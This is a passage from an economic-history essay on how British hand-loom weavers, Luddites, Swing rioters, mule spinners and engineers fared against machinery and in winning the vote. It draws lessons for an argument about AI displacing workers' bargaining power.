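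Weavers around Manchester then went on strike, but not all of them supported it. The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?* reproduces a handbill of 30 May in which weavers and other inhabitants of nearby Royton urged the strikers to return to work, arguing that the war had caused their distress and only peace would end it. Any gains the strikers won from individual employers did not last, since average earnings kept falling.

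Lancashire weavers petitioned Parliament again in 1809. One MP wanted to dismiss the petition as a kindness to them, but the Chancellor of the Exchequer thought that would look harsh, so the Commons let it lie on the table and did nothing more. A large strike in 1813 ended with strikers in gaol, because organising a strike was a crime. In the same year Parliament repealed the clauses of an Elizabethan law that let magistrates set wages. Cunningham notes that the Commons made no further inquiry, although weaving towns such as Bolton had petitioned to keep the clauses.

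After these refusals, weavers increasingly called for wider representation in Parliament. Their complaints peaked in 1818 and 1819. In August 1819, many weavers joined the crowd that gathered in St Peter's Field, Manchester, to demand reform. In the Peterloo Massacre, troops charged the crowd, killing more than a dozen people and injuring hundreds. The government responded with new laws against large meetings. Reform came only in 1832, and it gave few weavers a vote.

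### Breaking the looms, 1826

Another slump in 1826 cut the Colne family's weekly earnings from 19 shillings to under 12. Weavers were by then about 40 percent of the population of east Lancashire, according to The Open University's *‘Alas Poor Weavers’*. On 24 April a crowd of about 1,000 gathered near Accrington and set off to break power looms. Over the following days crowds destroyed more than 1,100 looms in Lancashire. The National Archives' *The Weavers’ Rising of 1826* calls this the most serious industrial sabotage since the Luddites.

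The soldiers' behaviour bears on the claim that rulers must treat people well because they need obedient troops. Lancaster Castle's *The Lancashire Riots* says that the first soldiers to meet the crowd did nothing to stop it, and that some gave the rioters their own rations. Two days later, at Chatterton, troops fired several hundred bullets into a crowd of about 3,000, so sympathy among the soldiers delayed the repression by two days at most. Scott (2026), in *The Weavers’ Uprising and Chatterton Massacre*, names six people the troops killed, while Lancaster Castle gives the number as four.

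The riots barely slowed the spread of power looms. Between 1820 and 1833 the number in Britain grew by an average of about 6,600 a year. The crowds destroyed roughly two months' worth of that growth, and a new loom cost only about £16.

### Committees, bills and a commission, 1834–1841

The weavers got a longer hearing in 1834 and 1835, when a select committee of MPs obtained by Maxwell took three volumes of evidence. Its report, which only 15 of the 67 members had voted for, blamed machinery, wartime taxes, changes to the currency, exports of yarn and cut-throat competition among employers, and recommended regulating wages.

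John Fielden, a mill owner and the MP for Oldham, drew up the resulting bill, which would have set up local boards to fix weaving rates. When Maxwell asked for leave to introduce it in 1835, the Commons refused by 129 votes to 41. According to Hansard's *Hand-loom Weavers*, Charles Poulett Thomson, who ran the Board of Trade, wanted the Commons to reject the bill at its first stage so that weavers would not be given false hopes.

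John Bowring, a free-trader with many weavers in his constituency, made the most detailed case against it. He said that a starving weaver would accept 9 shillings if nobody offered the legal 10, and that a higher wage would give employers a new reason to buy power looms. In deference to his constituents he promised not to vote, but he paired with a supporter of the bill, who then didn't vote either, so the bill lost a vote. Maxwell then tried a weaker bill that would only have published the prices employers paid for weaving, and that failed too.

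In July 1837 Maxwell asked instead for a royal commission, an official inquiry by appointed experts. Poulett Thomson objected that the committee had already collected all the evidence needed, but the Commons overruled the government by 53 votes to 45. Fielden complained that no commissioner had set out by December. He proposed that Parliament either raise weavers' wages or cut taxes on what they bought, but lost by 73 votes to 11. In the same speech he blamed refusals like these for the growing calls to extend the vote, a demand many weavers soon pursued through Chartism.

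When the commission finished its work in 1841, it rejected wage regulation and advised weavers to leave the trade and keep their children out of it. In 1844 some 5,000 inhabitants of Leigh were still petitioning the House of Lords to protect weavers, as The Spectator reported. By 1862 only about 3,000 cotton hand-loom weavers were left.

### Why they failed

Parliament turned the weavers down in a single sitting in 1808, when employers still needed them, so the refusal cannot be explained by their labour having lost its value. Trade was slack that year, but nearly all British cotton cloth still came from hand looms, and weavers had recently earned twice as much as factory workers.

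By the 1830s the low value of the weavers' work had ruined their other options. A strike put little pressure on an employer who could buy a power loom or find another hungry weaver. Bowring was also right that where a machine could make the same cloth, no law could raise the weaver's wage above the cost of the machine without destroying the job. His argument was weaker for patterned or fashionable cloth made in small quantities. Cunningham notes that in 1840 people still doubted that machines would ever weave it.

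Being scattered made it harder for weavers to strike together or hold to an agreed price. Poulett Thomson said in 1837 that they were spread over almost every county, and he used this to excuse the commission's slow progress, though in places like east Lancashire many lived close together. Weavers could still petition Parliament, and more than 112,000 people signed the petitions of the mid-1830s.

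Free-market doctrine had a stronger effect. A Commons committee declared in 1808 that a minimum wage was "wholly inadmissible in principle", and MPs repeated the argument for 30 years. Some, including Bowring and his fellow free-trader Joseph Hume, applied it consistently and also wanted to abolish the Corn Laws, but Parliament as a whole did not. One MP pointed out in 1835 that the House already fixed a minimum price for corn. Another, William Gillon, recalled that it had recently voted £20 million to compensate slave owners and £1 million for the Irish clergy, and asked why weavers deserved less.

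Unlike the weavers, the groups that Parliament helped were well represented in it. Gillon made this point in 1837, when he said that the clergy had family ties to the aristocracy and the weavers had none. The weavers' lack of the vote therefore seems the best explanation for why MPs enforced the doctrine so strictly against them in particular. The vote might not have saved their trade, but it might have brought them money, cheaper food or help moving to other work.

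MPs often described the weavers' proposals as delusions. In *The Making of the English Working Class*, Thompson (1963) argues against judging such people by whether later events proved them right, and wants to rescue the "obsolete" weaver from "the enormous condescension of posterity". Later policy gave some support to the weavers' proposals on wages, although Thompson's argument does not depend on this. In 1909, when most men could vote, Parliament set up boards to fix minimum pay in several badly paid trades.

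The weavers' political influence did not simply decline with the value of their work. In 1808 they got one afternoon's debate, but in the 1830s, when their labour was worth far less, they got two years of committee hearings and a commission that the government had opposed. They could still win attention through petitions and sympathetic MPs, but that attention never led to relief.

### What Ricardo changed his mind about

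David Ricardo, who lived through the collapse, entered Parliament in 1819 and told the Commons that year that machinery "did not lessen the demand for labour". Two years later he added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, in which he admitted that his opinion had changed considerably.

Ricardo gave the example of a capitalist who spends £13,000 a year employing workers to produce food and other necessaries worth £15,000. He keeps £2,000 as profit and uses the remaining £13,000 to employ workers again. One year he sets half of them to building a machine, so they produce only £7,500 worth of necessaries. After taking his usual £2,000, he has £5,500 left to employ workers the following year. He is no poorer, because he owns a machine worth £7,500, but he can now support fewer than half as many workers. Ricardo concluded that a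 machine can profit its owner while making workers redundant.

Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably changed Ricardo's mind, since he sat on a committee on poor relief and must have known about it. The timing fits, but the evidence is circumstantial. The writer John Barton had put a similar argument to Ricardo in 1817, and Ricardo had rejected it. Ricardo's example also concerns the cost of building a machine, whereas the weavers suffered from competition with finished machines. Some economic historians think Ricardo still expected higher productivity to raise saving, and eventually the demand for labour.

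Acemoglu and Johnson argue more broadly that workers benefit from technology only if it raises the demand for labour and they have the power, through unions or votes, to claim a share of the gains. Demand can rise because other work expands, as weaving did after spinning was mechanised, but technologies that create new tasks for people raise it more directly. They think early industrial Britain lacked both conditions, but that this was not inevitable, because people choose which machines to develop and how to organise work around them.

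The best evidence that workers' pay could rise without political power is Allen's comparison of wages within Lancashire. Around 1770, weavers, farm labourers and building labourers earned about the same. Over the next 90 years building labourers' real earnings rose steadily, until they earned three to four times as much as the weavers. The building labourers lived under the same laws as the weavers and had no more political power, so rising demand for their work was apparently enough to raise their pay. Historians also broadly agree that real wages were growing steadily nationwide by the late 1830s, some 30 years before many working men could vote.

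Cotton factory workers are better evidence for Acemoglu and Johnson's argument. Their numbers grew from 90,000 to 126,000 between 1806 and 1820, yet their real wages fell by about 10 percent and then rose little until about 1850. Employers informally agreed not to hire workers who had left other mills in the area, while the law stopped workers from combining. Weak bargaining power may not fully explain their wages, however, since many of these workers were women and children with few other jobs open to them.

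Acemoglu and Johnson are therefore probably right that power affects how much workers gain, but they go too far in treating it as a requirement. The building labourers' success depended on having work that no machine could yet do, an advantage the weavers lacked.

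## How strikes, machine breaking and wage costs shaped machinery

The hand-loom weavers could not stop the power loom, but by the time it spread they were among the weakest workers in Britain. Workers in other trades had more bargaining power. They could try to stop or delay a machine, change the terms on which employers used it, or change what inventors tried to build. Their high wages may also have led inventors to design machines that the workers themselves did not want.

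### Breaking machines to keep them out

The Luddites broke machines in the Midlands and the north between 1811 and 1816. In the Midlands most of them were framework knitters, who made stockings on frames, hand-powered machines invented more than 200 years earlier. They accepted the frame itself but objected to employers who cut piece rates, hired people without an apprenticeship and used wide frames to make cheap stockings that soon fell apart. They often spared the frames of employers who paid the customary rates, and the historian Eric Hobsbawm later called their method "collective bargaining by riot". In the first year they destroyed about 1,000 of the region's roughly 25,000 frames. Some employers raised their rates for a time, but in 1812 the House of Lords rejected a bill to regulate the trade.

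The croppers of Yorkshire did want to keep machines out. They finished woollen cloth by raising its surface and trimming it with heavy hand shears. Gig mills could raise the surface, and shearing frames could trim it. A Tudor statute had banned the gig mill, and the croppers had helped to keep it rare by refusing to work for masters who used it. In April 1812 they attacked Rawfolds Mill near Cleckheaton, but the owner and a handful of defenders drove them off. According to figures Thompson cites, Yorkshire had 5 gig mills in 1806 and 72 in 1817, while the number of machine-driven shears rose from 100 to 1,462. By then about a third of the county's croppers had no work. The croppers' years of refusing to work with the machines seem to have delayed the machines' spread for longer than the riots did.

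In response to the Luddites, Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, the government sent about 12,000 troops to the disturbed counties, and the authorities at York hanged 17 men in January 1813. Violence could still drive a machine out of a district. After Luddites wrecked more than 50 lace machines at John Heathcoat's factory in Loughborough in 1816, he moved the business to Devon, but the move did not remove the machines from the country.

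Farm labourers gained more by breaking threshing machines. Men had always threshed grain by hand, beating it loose from the husks with a flail, and the work provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. A horse-driven threshing machine raised output per worker about fivefold. In August 1830 riots broke out in Kent and spread across 45 counties. There were more than 3,000 incidents of arson, machine breaking and other unrest, many of which followed threatening letters signed "Captain Swing". Crowds attacked 514 threshing machines before the end of the year.

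It was unclear how much the machines had contributed to the riots, because 1830 also brought a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to 1830 for advertisements that mentioned a threshing machine, usually for the sale or letting of a farm that had one. They added machines listed in official farming surveys and compared 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6 percent in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1 percent in parishes with at least one.

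That difference alone doesn't prove that the machines caused the riots. Farmers who expected trouble might have avoided buying them, or some other local condition might have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. The early machines were profitable only for wheat, which farmers preferred to grow on lighter soils, so parishes on heavy clay had fewer machines for reasons unrelated to their labourers' anger. Clay parishes also had fewer riots in 1830–1832, although soil had made no difference to unrest before then. This is good evidence that the machines were a cause.

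The size of the effect is less certain. In the simple comparison, each recorded machine is associated with 0.35 to 0.39 extra riots. The soil method gives 6.4 to 6.6, which is hard to believe for a single machine when the average parish had 0.3 riots. Machines missing from the records probably explain much of the gap. Crowds attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of these had appeared in the advertisements. If the sources include only about one machine in nine everywhere, the soil estimate should be divided by nine, which means each machine caused roughly 0.7 riots, still a large effect.

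Caprettini and Voth also found that the link between machines and riots was about three times as strong in the half of parishes farther from manufacturing towns. They treat this as only suggestive, but it fits the bargaining model. A displaced thresher near a town could more easily find other work, so his other options (b) were better and he had less reason to riot.

### Whether farmers gave the machines up

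The army put the riots down. Courts passed 252 death sentences. The authorities carried out 19 of them and transported nearly 500 people to Australia. Yet Collins reports in *The Diffusion of the Threshing Machine in Britain, 1790-1880* that many farmers laid their machines aside, either to placate the labourers or on their landlords' instructions. Some magistrates openly urged farmers to do this until the Home Secretary, Lord Melbourne, told them to stop in December 1830.

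Threshing machines began to spread faster after 1835, when farms needed more labour, and faster still after 1850, as labourers left for the towns. According to Collins, the riots of 1830 still influenced employers in the 1860s. Many at first threshed only their wheat by machine and kept the flail for barley, to avoid displacing too many men at once. Cost may also partly explain this choice, since barley was cheaper to thresh by hand. An earlier draft of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas that had rioted. This finding deserves less weight because the published article's abstract omits it.

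The labourers therefore probably won a delay of several years, while the Lancashire weavers who broke power looms in 1826 won almost none. Employers could easily replace the work of both groups, and troops suppressed both, but farmers and mill owners faced different costs and risks. A farmer who replaced his threshers with a machine saved their winter wages, but he then had to help support them through the poor rate, the local tax that paid for poor relief. Some parish authorities even subsidised farmers who kept using the flail. One Northamptonshire farmer said he hardly ever used a machine because his populous parish never had enough work for its labourers. A mill owner's poor rates depended much less on whether he used power looms, and he had to compete with every other mill in the country. Farmers also owned barns and ricks that anyone could set on fire at night, and soldiers could not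 guard them all.

People with hardly any bargaining power in the labour market delayed the adoption of a machine. The delay lasted longest where the machine saved little, and it ended once labour became scarcer and the machine threatened fewer people.

### How spinners kept control of the self-acting mule

More often, employers introduced the machine anyway, and the dispute became about who would work it and for what pay. In cotton spinning, workers won much of that dispute. A spinning mule drew out and twisted hundreds of threads at once on a moving carriage. On the hand mule, the spinner pushed the heavy carriage back and controlled how the yarn wound on, which took strength and years of practice. The self-acting mule, which the engineer Richard Roberts patented in 1825, did both mechanically. Andrew Ure, an enthusiast for the factory system, wrote in 1835 that the constant aim of improvements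 in machinery was to do away with human labour, or to replace men with women and children.

Male spinners kept their jobs in Lancashire, and William Lazonick's *Industrial Relations and Technical Change* (1979) explains how. The spinner, now called a minder, ran a pair of mules with assistants called piecers, who joined broken threads. He recruited and supervised his piecers and paid them a fixed wage out of his own piece-rate earnings. An employer could have put a salaried foreman in charge of cheaper workers, but the minder was already doing the foreman's job. Most Lancashire firms were also small and competed hard with one another, so few wanted to endure a long strike to get rid of him.

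The minders' unions used this position to negotiate price lists, which set the piece rate for each type of yarn and machine throughout a district. The lists mattered most when machinery improved. If a faster mule raised a minder's weekly output by 10 percent, he would earn 10 percent more at the same piece rate. If the employer cut the rate in proportion, he would earn nothing extra for keeping up with a faster machine. The Oldham list of the 1870s split the gain from running above a standard speed about equally between employer and minder, so the minder would have earned roughly 5 percent more. Such lists influenced technology only modestly, because employers could still speed up the mules as long as they shared the gain.

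The arrangement was much worse for the piecers. The senior piecer was often a grown man who could do most of the minder's work but earned half the minder's pay or less, and he might wait many years for his own pair of mules. The minder gained by getting more work out of his piecers, whose wages did not rise with output. The spinners had been defending their authority over other workers, among other things.

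Some historians have also blamed the unions for Lancashire's slow change to ring spinning, a simpler method that mostly employed women. Others think Lancashire kept its mules because they suited its fine yarns and experienced workers. If the unions did slow the change, their negotiating delayed new machinery for longer than the Luddites' machine breaking did.

### What the engineers lost in 1898

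Engineering workers had a similar dispute and lost it. In the 1890s firms were buying new machine tools, such as turret lathes and milling machines, which somebody with a few months' training could operate. The Amalgamated Society of Engineers, the skilled men's union, insisted that its members operate them at the full skilled rate. When its London branches demanded an eight-hour day in 1897, a new national federation of employers locked union members out across the country from July until the following January.

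The union gave in, and the settlement of 1898 let employers put anyone they thought suitable on a machine, at whatever rate that person would accept. Employers could also use piecework, hire non-union labour and take on as many apprentices as they liked. The demand for an eight-hour day was dropped. The union kept the right to bargain collectively over wages, and the two sides agreed on a procedure for handling disputes before anybody stopped work.

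The engineers' labour had not lost its value, since trade was good and employers still needed skilled men to set up the machines and build most of the products. In the bargaining model, the settlement reduced s, the workers' share of the surplus, because employers had learned to act together and could outlast the union's funds. Employers won the right to put cheaper workers on the machines, but they could not yet do without skilled men, so the workshops changed less than the text of the settlement suggests. By the employers' own figures, skilled men still made up about 60 percent of the workforce in 1914.

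### Strikes that led to inventions

The minders' success followed an earlier defeat, when mill owners ordered the self-acting mule to break a strike. In 1824 and 1825 spinners stopped work in the cotton towns east of Manchester, and the owners asked Roberts to make the mule run without a skilled spinner. According to Samuel Smiles, who wrote popular lives of engineers, Roberts refused twice before agreeing. Kristine Bruland (1982), in *Industrial Conflict as a Source of Technical Innovation*, used this and two other cases from the British textile industry to argue that strikes directly affected what people invented. Employers faced a group of workers who could halt the whole mill, so they paid for a machine to do that particular job.

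Employers at the time often described their motives this way. After a strike in 1837, the engineer William Fairbairn had a riveting machine built to replace his boilermakers. Edward Tufnell, who wrote a book about trade unions in 1834, credited the wool-combing machine to a strike the previous year.

Cases like these can't show how often strikes led to no invention at all. Inventors had also been trying to build a self-acting mule since the 1790s, so the idea wasn't new in 1824. An observer said in 1836 that manufacturers pursued it most eagerly when they faced a strike or the threat of one. This suggests that strikes affected the timing and funding more than the idea itself.

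Aurich and Dittmar (2023), in *The Political Economy of Innovation in the Industrial Revolution*, collected more than 500 strike reports from *The Times* between 1790 and 1849, sorted them by industry and compared them with the number of patents in the same industry and year. Across 21 industries, each extra strike report was associated with 1.8 percent more patents. In textiles, the figure was 0.6 percent before 1824, when unions were illegal, and 4.2 percent afterwards. At the later rate, ten extra reports in a year would be associated with about 50 percent more patents.

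Booms or high wages could instead explain both the strikes and the inventions. But the result for textiles holds when Aurich and Dittmar allow for each industry's wages and output, although they could do this for only a few industries. They also found no sign that inventions led to strikes the following year. Hand-mule spinners' wages were not rising before Roberts invented his machine, which also fits the argument. Mill owners apparently worried more about the disruption than about the wage itself.

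The study is still a preliminary draft. Its most notable result comes from a single industry over 26 years, when much changed besides the law on unions. Reports in *The Times* reflect how newsworthy a strike was as well as how large. Most of the patents have no known connection to the strikers' own jobs. Strikes were associated with more good-quality patents, including those in the top quarter, but not with more in the top 5 percent, so the study gives no evidence that strikes produced the great inventions of the period.

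Aurich and Dittmar find that textile patents shifted after 1824 towards tasks whose workers had not previously had unions. The pay of women and less skilled workers rose relative to that of skilled men. The self-acting mule followed this pattern at first. The men who worked it earned less than hand-mule spinners had, and hand-mule spinners' wages also fell once employers had an alternative. Strikes by well-organised men seem to have encouraged machines that created work for other people.

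### High wages and cheap coal

Wages can influence invention even if nobody goes on strike. In *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009), Allen argued that the famous machines appeared in Britain because British wages were high and British coal was cheap. An inventor recovers the cost of developing a machine only if enough people find it worth buying. A machine that saves labour by using more capital and fuel is worth buying where labour is expensive and fuel is cheap.

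Allen's best-known example is the spinning jenny, a hand-turned machine that James Hargreaves developed in Lancashire in the 1760s. It let one woman spin many threads at once. Allen assumed that she spun for the equivalent of 100 full days a year and that the jenny tripled her output, so the same amount of yarn took a third of the time, which saved about 67 days of wages a year. He also assumed that the jenny lasted ten years and that its upkeep cost a tenth of its price each year.

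| | England (pence) | France (sous) |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a jenny | 840 | 2,800 |
| Spinner's daily wage | 6.25 | 9 |
| Price in days of wages | 134 | 311 |
| Wages saved per year | 417 | 600 |
| Upkeep per year | 84 | 280 |
| Net saving per year | 333 | 320 |
| Annual return over ten years | 38% | 2.5% |

A French spinner who bought a spinning jenny would barely have got her money back, while in England it was an excellent investment. By about 1790 England had some 20,000 jennies and France about 900. Allen makes a similar argument about steam. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712, the first practical steam engine, burned so much coal that it was rarely worth running except at coal mines. Britain had many coal mines, so engineers there had a reason to keep improving the engine until it was profitable elsewhere.

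Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider dispute the wage in the table. In *Spinning the Industrial Revolution* (2019), they collected extensive evidence on hand spinners' earnings and concluded that spinning was badly paid and that wages had not risen much before the jenny appeared. Allen has answered them at length. He and his critics also disagree about how much yarn a woman could spin in a day, which affects any estimate of the daily wage because spinners were paid by the piece.

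If English spinners earned 4 pence a day instead of 6.25, a jenny would save 267 pence a year in wages, or 183 after upkeep, and the return would drop to about 17 percent. An English spinner would still have had a good reason to buy one, and a better reason than a French spinner had, so Allen's explanation of why the jenny spread faster in England than in France could still hold. The lower wage would do more damage to his explanation of why people invented it, because it would be odd to say that high wages caused the invention if spinning was among the worst-paid jobs in the country.

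Morgan Kelly, Joel Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda accept that British wages were higher than French ones, but argue in *Precocious Albion* (2014) that British workers were also better fed and more skilled, and so produced more. If a British worker earns 40 percent more than a French one and also produces 40 percent more, an employer pays the same for each piece of work and has no extra reason to buy a machine. In their view, Britain's advantage was its supply of skilled craftsmen, such as millwrights and clockmakers, who could turn ideas into working machines. Their later comparison of 41 English counties found that industry grew up where wages had been low and mechanical skills plentiful, which is hard to reconcile with Allen's argument that high wages encouraged mechanisation.

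Comparisons between two countries can hardly settle this, because Britain and France differed in so many other ways.

### Labour scarcity in wartime

A better test compares places within Britain where labour became scarce for an outside reason, such as the wars with France between 1793 and 1815. At their peak, the army and navy held more than 350,000 men, between 10 and 14 percent of adult men in Great Britain. *Fighting for Growth* (Voth, Caprettini and Trew, 2022) uses muster rolls to find where recruits came from, and newspaper advertisements and farming surveys to find which farms had machines. It divides England and Wales into about 2,600 equal cells and counts 4,875 machines. Of these, 3,878, mainly threshing machines, replaced work that people had done by hand. The other 997, such as turnip cutters, did jobs that farms had mostly not done before.

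At least half of the navy's recruits appear to have served involuntarily, and warships often sent small boats ashore to seize men. The biggest ships needed water about 15 metres deep, and the small boats could not be rowed very far. So among places near the coast, those closer to deep water lost more men, for reasons unconnected with their farming.

Two districts in Norfolk illustrate the method. Smithdon and Clackclose had similar populations and equally good wheat land, and about two in five workers in each had jobs in farming. Smithdon was 2.4 kilometres from deep water, while Clackclose was 39 kilometres away. The navy recruited in Smithdon but not in Clackclose, and Smithdon ended up with 14 labour-saving machines, compared with 7 in Clackclose.

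Across all the coastal cells, an increase of one standard deviation in naval recruitment (a typical difference between one place and another) raised the number of labour-saving machines by 0.57 to 0.92 standard deviations. Recruitment had no clear effect on other machines, such as turnip cutters. This contrast is the strongest part of the study, because if farmers near deep water had simply been richer or keener on new methods, they should have bought more of the other machines too. Voth and colleagues also found that where the navy recruited nobody, distance from deep water made no difference to machinery.

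The size of the effect is less certain. Surviving records give locations for only a fraction of the sailors, and a simple comparison across the whole country that also counts soldiers gives a figure of 0.2 or less. The advertisements also run to 1830, so they include machines that farmers bought after the wars ended. In a 2026 version, Voth and colleagues write more cautiously that the evidence "suggests" a causal link. Still, this is the best evidence that scarce labour led British employers to buy machines that replaced it.

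The study supports only part of Allen's thesis, because it mainly concerns who bought machines that already existed. It has some evidence on improvement, since counties that had lost more men to the forces entered more productive threshing machines at agricultural shows between 1841 and 1872. The effect of recruitment on the number of machines was also stronger in places that had trained wheelwrights or watchmakers. Scarce labour gave farmers a reason to buy a machine, but Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda are probably right that skills mattered too, because somebody nearby had to be able to build and repair it.

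War made farm labour scarce for about 20 years, which led farmers to use threshing machines, and they kept using them long after the men had come home and labour was plentiful again. In 1832 the parish of Burnham in Buckinghamshire told an official inquiry that a threshing machine finished in two months what had taken the men ten, and that farmers had employed fewer hands as soon as they began using it, although wages had not changed. Caprettini and Voth found more riots in 1830 in parishes where women had outnumbered men in 1801, which may mean that returning soldiers took part.

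### Whether workers got the machines they wanted

British workers mostly got the opposite of what they wanted from invention. Mill owners paid Roberts to build a machine to replace the spinners because the spinners could stop the mills, and farmers near naval anchorages bought threshing machines because men were hard to find. In both cases workers influenced technology because their labour was valuable, but the result was machines meant to replace them. There is no comparable British evidence that workers' strength led inventors to build machines that made their jobs better. Employers decided what to pay inventors for, and unions had neither the money nor much opportunity to commission machines themselves.

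Workers did better when they bargained over the terms on which machines were used. Mule minders kept their jobs, their authority and a share of the gains for decades, because mules still needed operators and the minders had made themselves useful to employers in other ways. Power looms needed operators too, but mills could easily hire women and children instead of hand-loom weavers, so the weavers had no similar bargaining position.

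Machines did not always hurt the workers they replaced. When threshing machines spread after 1850, labourers were leaving for better jobs and hardly anyone rioted. The same machines had caused misery in 1830 because labourers had so little other winter work.

These historical cases support the third link in the disempowerment argument, that bargaining power lets workers steer technology, less strongly than its proponents need. If labour lost its value, workers would lose an influence on invention that had often worked against them. They would also lose the kind of influence the minders had, and that would be a real loss. An AI system that needed no operator would leave nobody in the minders' position.

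The farm labourers of 1830 are the main exception, since they delayed the adoption of threshing machines when their work was worth very little. They could do this because farmers were vulnerable to arson and were already paying to support the unemployed. A company that replaces its staff with AI can protect its property much more easily than those farmers could, and it pays little to support the people it dismisses unless the law requires it to.

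## Did workers get the vote because they were needed?

Parliament extended the vote in four large steps, in 1832, 1867, 1884 and 1918. Employers' demand for labour grew over most of that period, so the trend fits the claim that people gain a political voice when others need their work. But it also fits explanations in which fear of revolution, competition between politicians or the demands of war mattered more than the value of labour. The dates of the reforms, and of the failed campaigns between them, help distinguish these explanations.

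### Who could vote

Before 1832 the rules on who could vote varied from place to place and were mostly about property. Manchester and Birmingham had no MPs, while landowners could in effect appoint the MPs for some nearly empty boroughs. *Democratizing from Within* (Basu, Boix and colleagues, 2022) estimates the share of adult men who could vote after each reform. No women could vote until 1918, so until then the share of all adults was about half as large.

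| | Adult men | All adults (approximate) | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1832 | 11.8% | 6% | – |
| After 1832 | 17.4% | 9% | Townsmen occupying property worth £10 a year, and more tenant farmers |
| After 1867 | 33% | 16% | Most settled householders in the towns |
| After 1884 | About 55% | 27% | Similar householders in the countryside |
| After 1918 | Nearly all | 75% | The remaining men over 21, and women over 30 who met a property qualification |

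Other counts differ a little. UK Parliament, for example, puts the share of men after 1884 at 60 percent.

Under the 1832 rules, the share of men who could vote varied widely from town to town. *How many people could vote in the UK* (Spychal 2026) gives figures for 1847. The £10 rule admitted at most 9 percent of men in Stoke, where rents were low, and 25 percent in the London borough of Lambeth. In Merthyr Tydfil, a centre of the iron industry, one man in 16 could vote. In Coventry, where many men wove silk ribbon, the figure may have been close to half, because Parliament had kept some older and more generous voting rights there. Ironworkers were probably in greater demand than ribbon weavers, so the value of local labour did not decide which towns had many voters.

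Within a town, a man's earnings mattered much more. He needed a good wage to rent a £10 house, and until 1918 a townsman who had received poor relief in the previous year lost his vote. A worker whose trade collapsed could therefore lose his vote too. Rising pay had the opposite effect. By 1839 the share of men with the vote had risen from 17.4 to 19.4 percent without any new law, which Basu and colleagues attribute to trends in wages and population.

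### Fear of revolution and the 1832 Act

The landowners who dominated Parliament had good reason to keep the vote to themselves, since poorer voters might tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that the landowners extended the vote because they feared a revolution and could not prevent one by promising money. Everyone knew the rich could stop paying once the crisis had passed. Voting rights are much harder to take back, so granting them made the promise to share wealth believable.

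A simplified version of their model shows when money is enough. Suppose a poor family has an income of 10 a year, and the most the state can add to it is 4. In a democracy the family gets the extra 4 every year and has 14. After a revolution, which destroys much of the country's wealth, it would have 12. If the rich keep power, they pay the 4 only in years when a revolution is possible. Let q be the chance that any future year is like that, and suppose people value each year's income 10 percent less than the previous year's. In a year of unrest, the family's prospects under the rich are then worth, as a yearly average,

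0.1 × 14 + 0.9 × (10 + 4q) = 10.4 + 3.6q

If q is 0.2, this comes to 11.1. That is less than the 12 workers would get from a revolution, so the rich have to concede the vote. If q is 0.6, it comes to 12.6, and the rich can keep power by paying. The threshold is about 0.44. A working class that can threaten revolt nearly all the time is therefore less likely to get the vote, because the rich will have to keep paying. Acemoglu and Robinson think this is why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state before it became a real democracy.

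In this model the poor have influence because they are numerous and could seize property, even though the rich don't need their labour.

The events of 1830–1832 fit the argument well. Earl Grey became prime minister in November 1830, at the height of the Swing riots by farm labourers. He led the Whigs, who favoured limited reform, against the Tories, who opposed it. He told the Lords that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". His reform bill passed its first major Commons vote in March 1831 by 302 to 301. Grey then called an election that amounted to a referendum on reform, and won comfortably. The Lords rejected the bill that autumn. When Grey offered to resign in May 1832, protests broke out across the industrial towns, and the King promised to create enough new lords to pass the bill. The Tory lords then gave way.

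Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, tested whether fear affected the 1831 election. They mapped 2,818 Swing riots and counted those within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. They then tested whether constituencies with more riots nearby elected more Whigs and Radicals, the reformers' allies, after allowing for each constituency's 1826 vote, economy and voting rules.

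Each extra riot near a constituency was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in the reformers' share of its seats. The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, which implies a gain of about 4.5 points. Reformers' share rose from 42.9 percent in 1830 to 56.6 percent in 1831, so on this estimate the riots account for about a third of the increase, although Aidt and Franck put it at about half. When they compared constituencies that had at least two riots nearby with otherwise similar ones that had one or none, they found a larger effect of 11 to 16 points, with wide margins of error.

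The result passes some demanding checks. Local riots do not predict the results of the 1830 election, which took place before nearly all of them, and riots 50 to 75 kilometres away had no clear effect in 1831. The unrest spread along the roads from Kent. When Aidt and Franck used travel time from Kent to predict how many riots a constituency would have, they again found a large effect.

MPs seem to have reacted differently from voters. Aidt and Franck, in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, examined the one-vote victory of March 1831 and found that rural riots made no difference to how MPs voted, perhaps because most MPs did not live in the places they represented. Violence in towns had some effect, but petitions and peaceful meetings had more. MPs were also more likely to support the bill if their own counties stood to gain seats. Each of these influences was large enough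 to have changed the result. The distinction between peaceful pressure and fear is not sharp, however, because a huge orderly meeting can also worry a government.

Fear of revolt therefore probably helped to pass the Act, but the labourers who caused much of that fear still had no vote after 1832. Real wages had also grown little by most estimates. The new voters were mostly middle-class. Aidt and Franck suggest that limited reform appealed to existing voters partly because it might separate radical leaders from the poor. The rioters had influenced politics even though their winter work was worth little in 1830, but they had no control over how Parliament responded.

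### Why the Chartists failed

Workers whom the Act had left out soon organised their own campaign. In 1838 the London Working Men's Association published the People's Charter, which demanded a vote for every man, a secret ballot and four other reforms. Its supporters, the Chartists, petitioned Parliament in 1839, 1842 and 1848. The 1842 petition had more than three million signatures, several times the number of people who could vote. The Commons rejected the first petition by 235 votes to 46 and the second by a similar margin, and the movement collapsed after the third.

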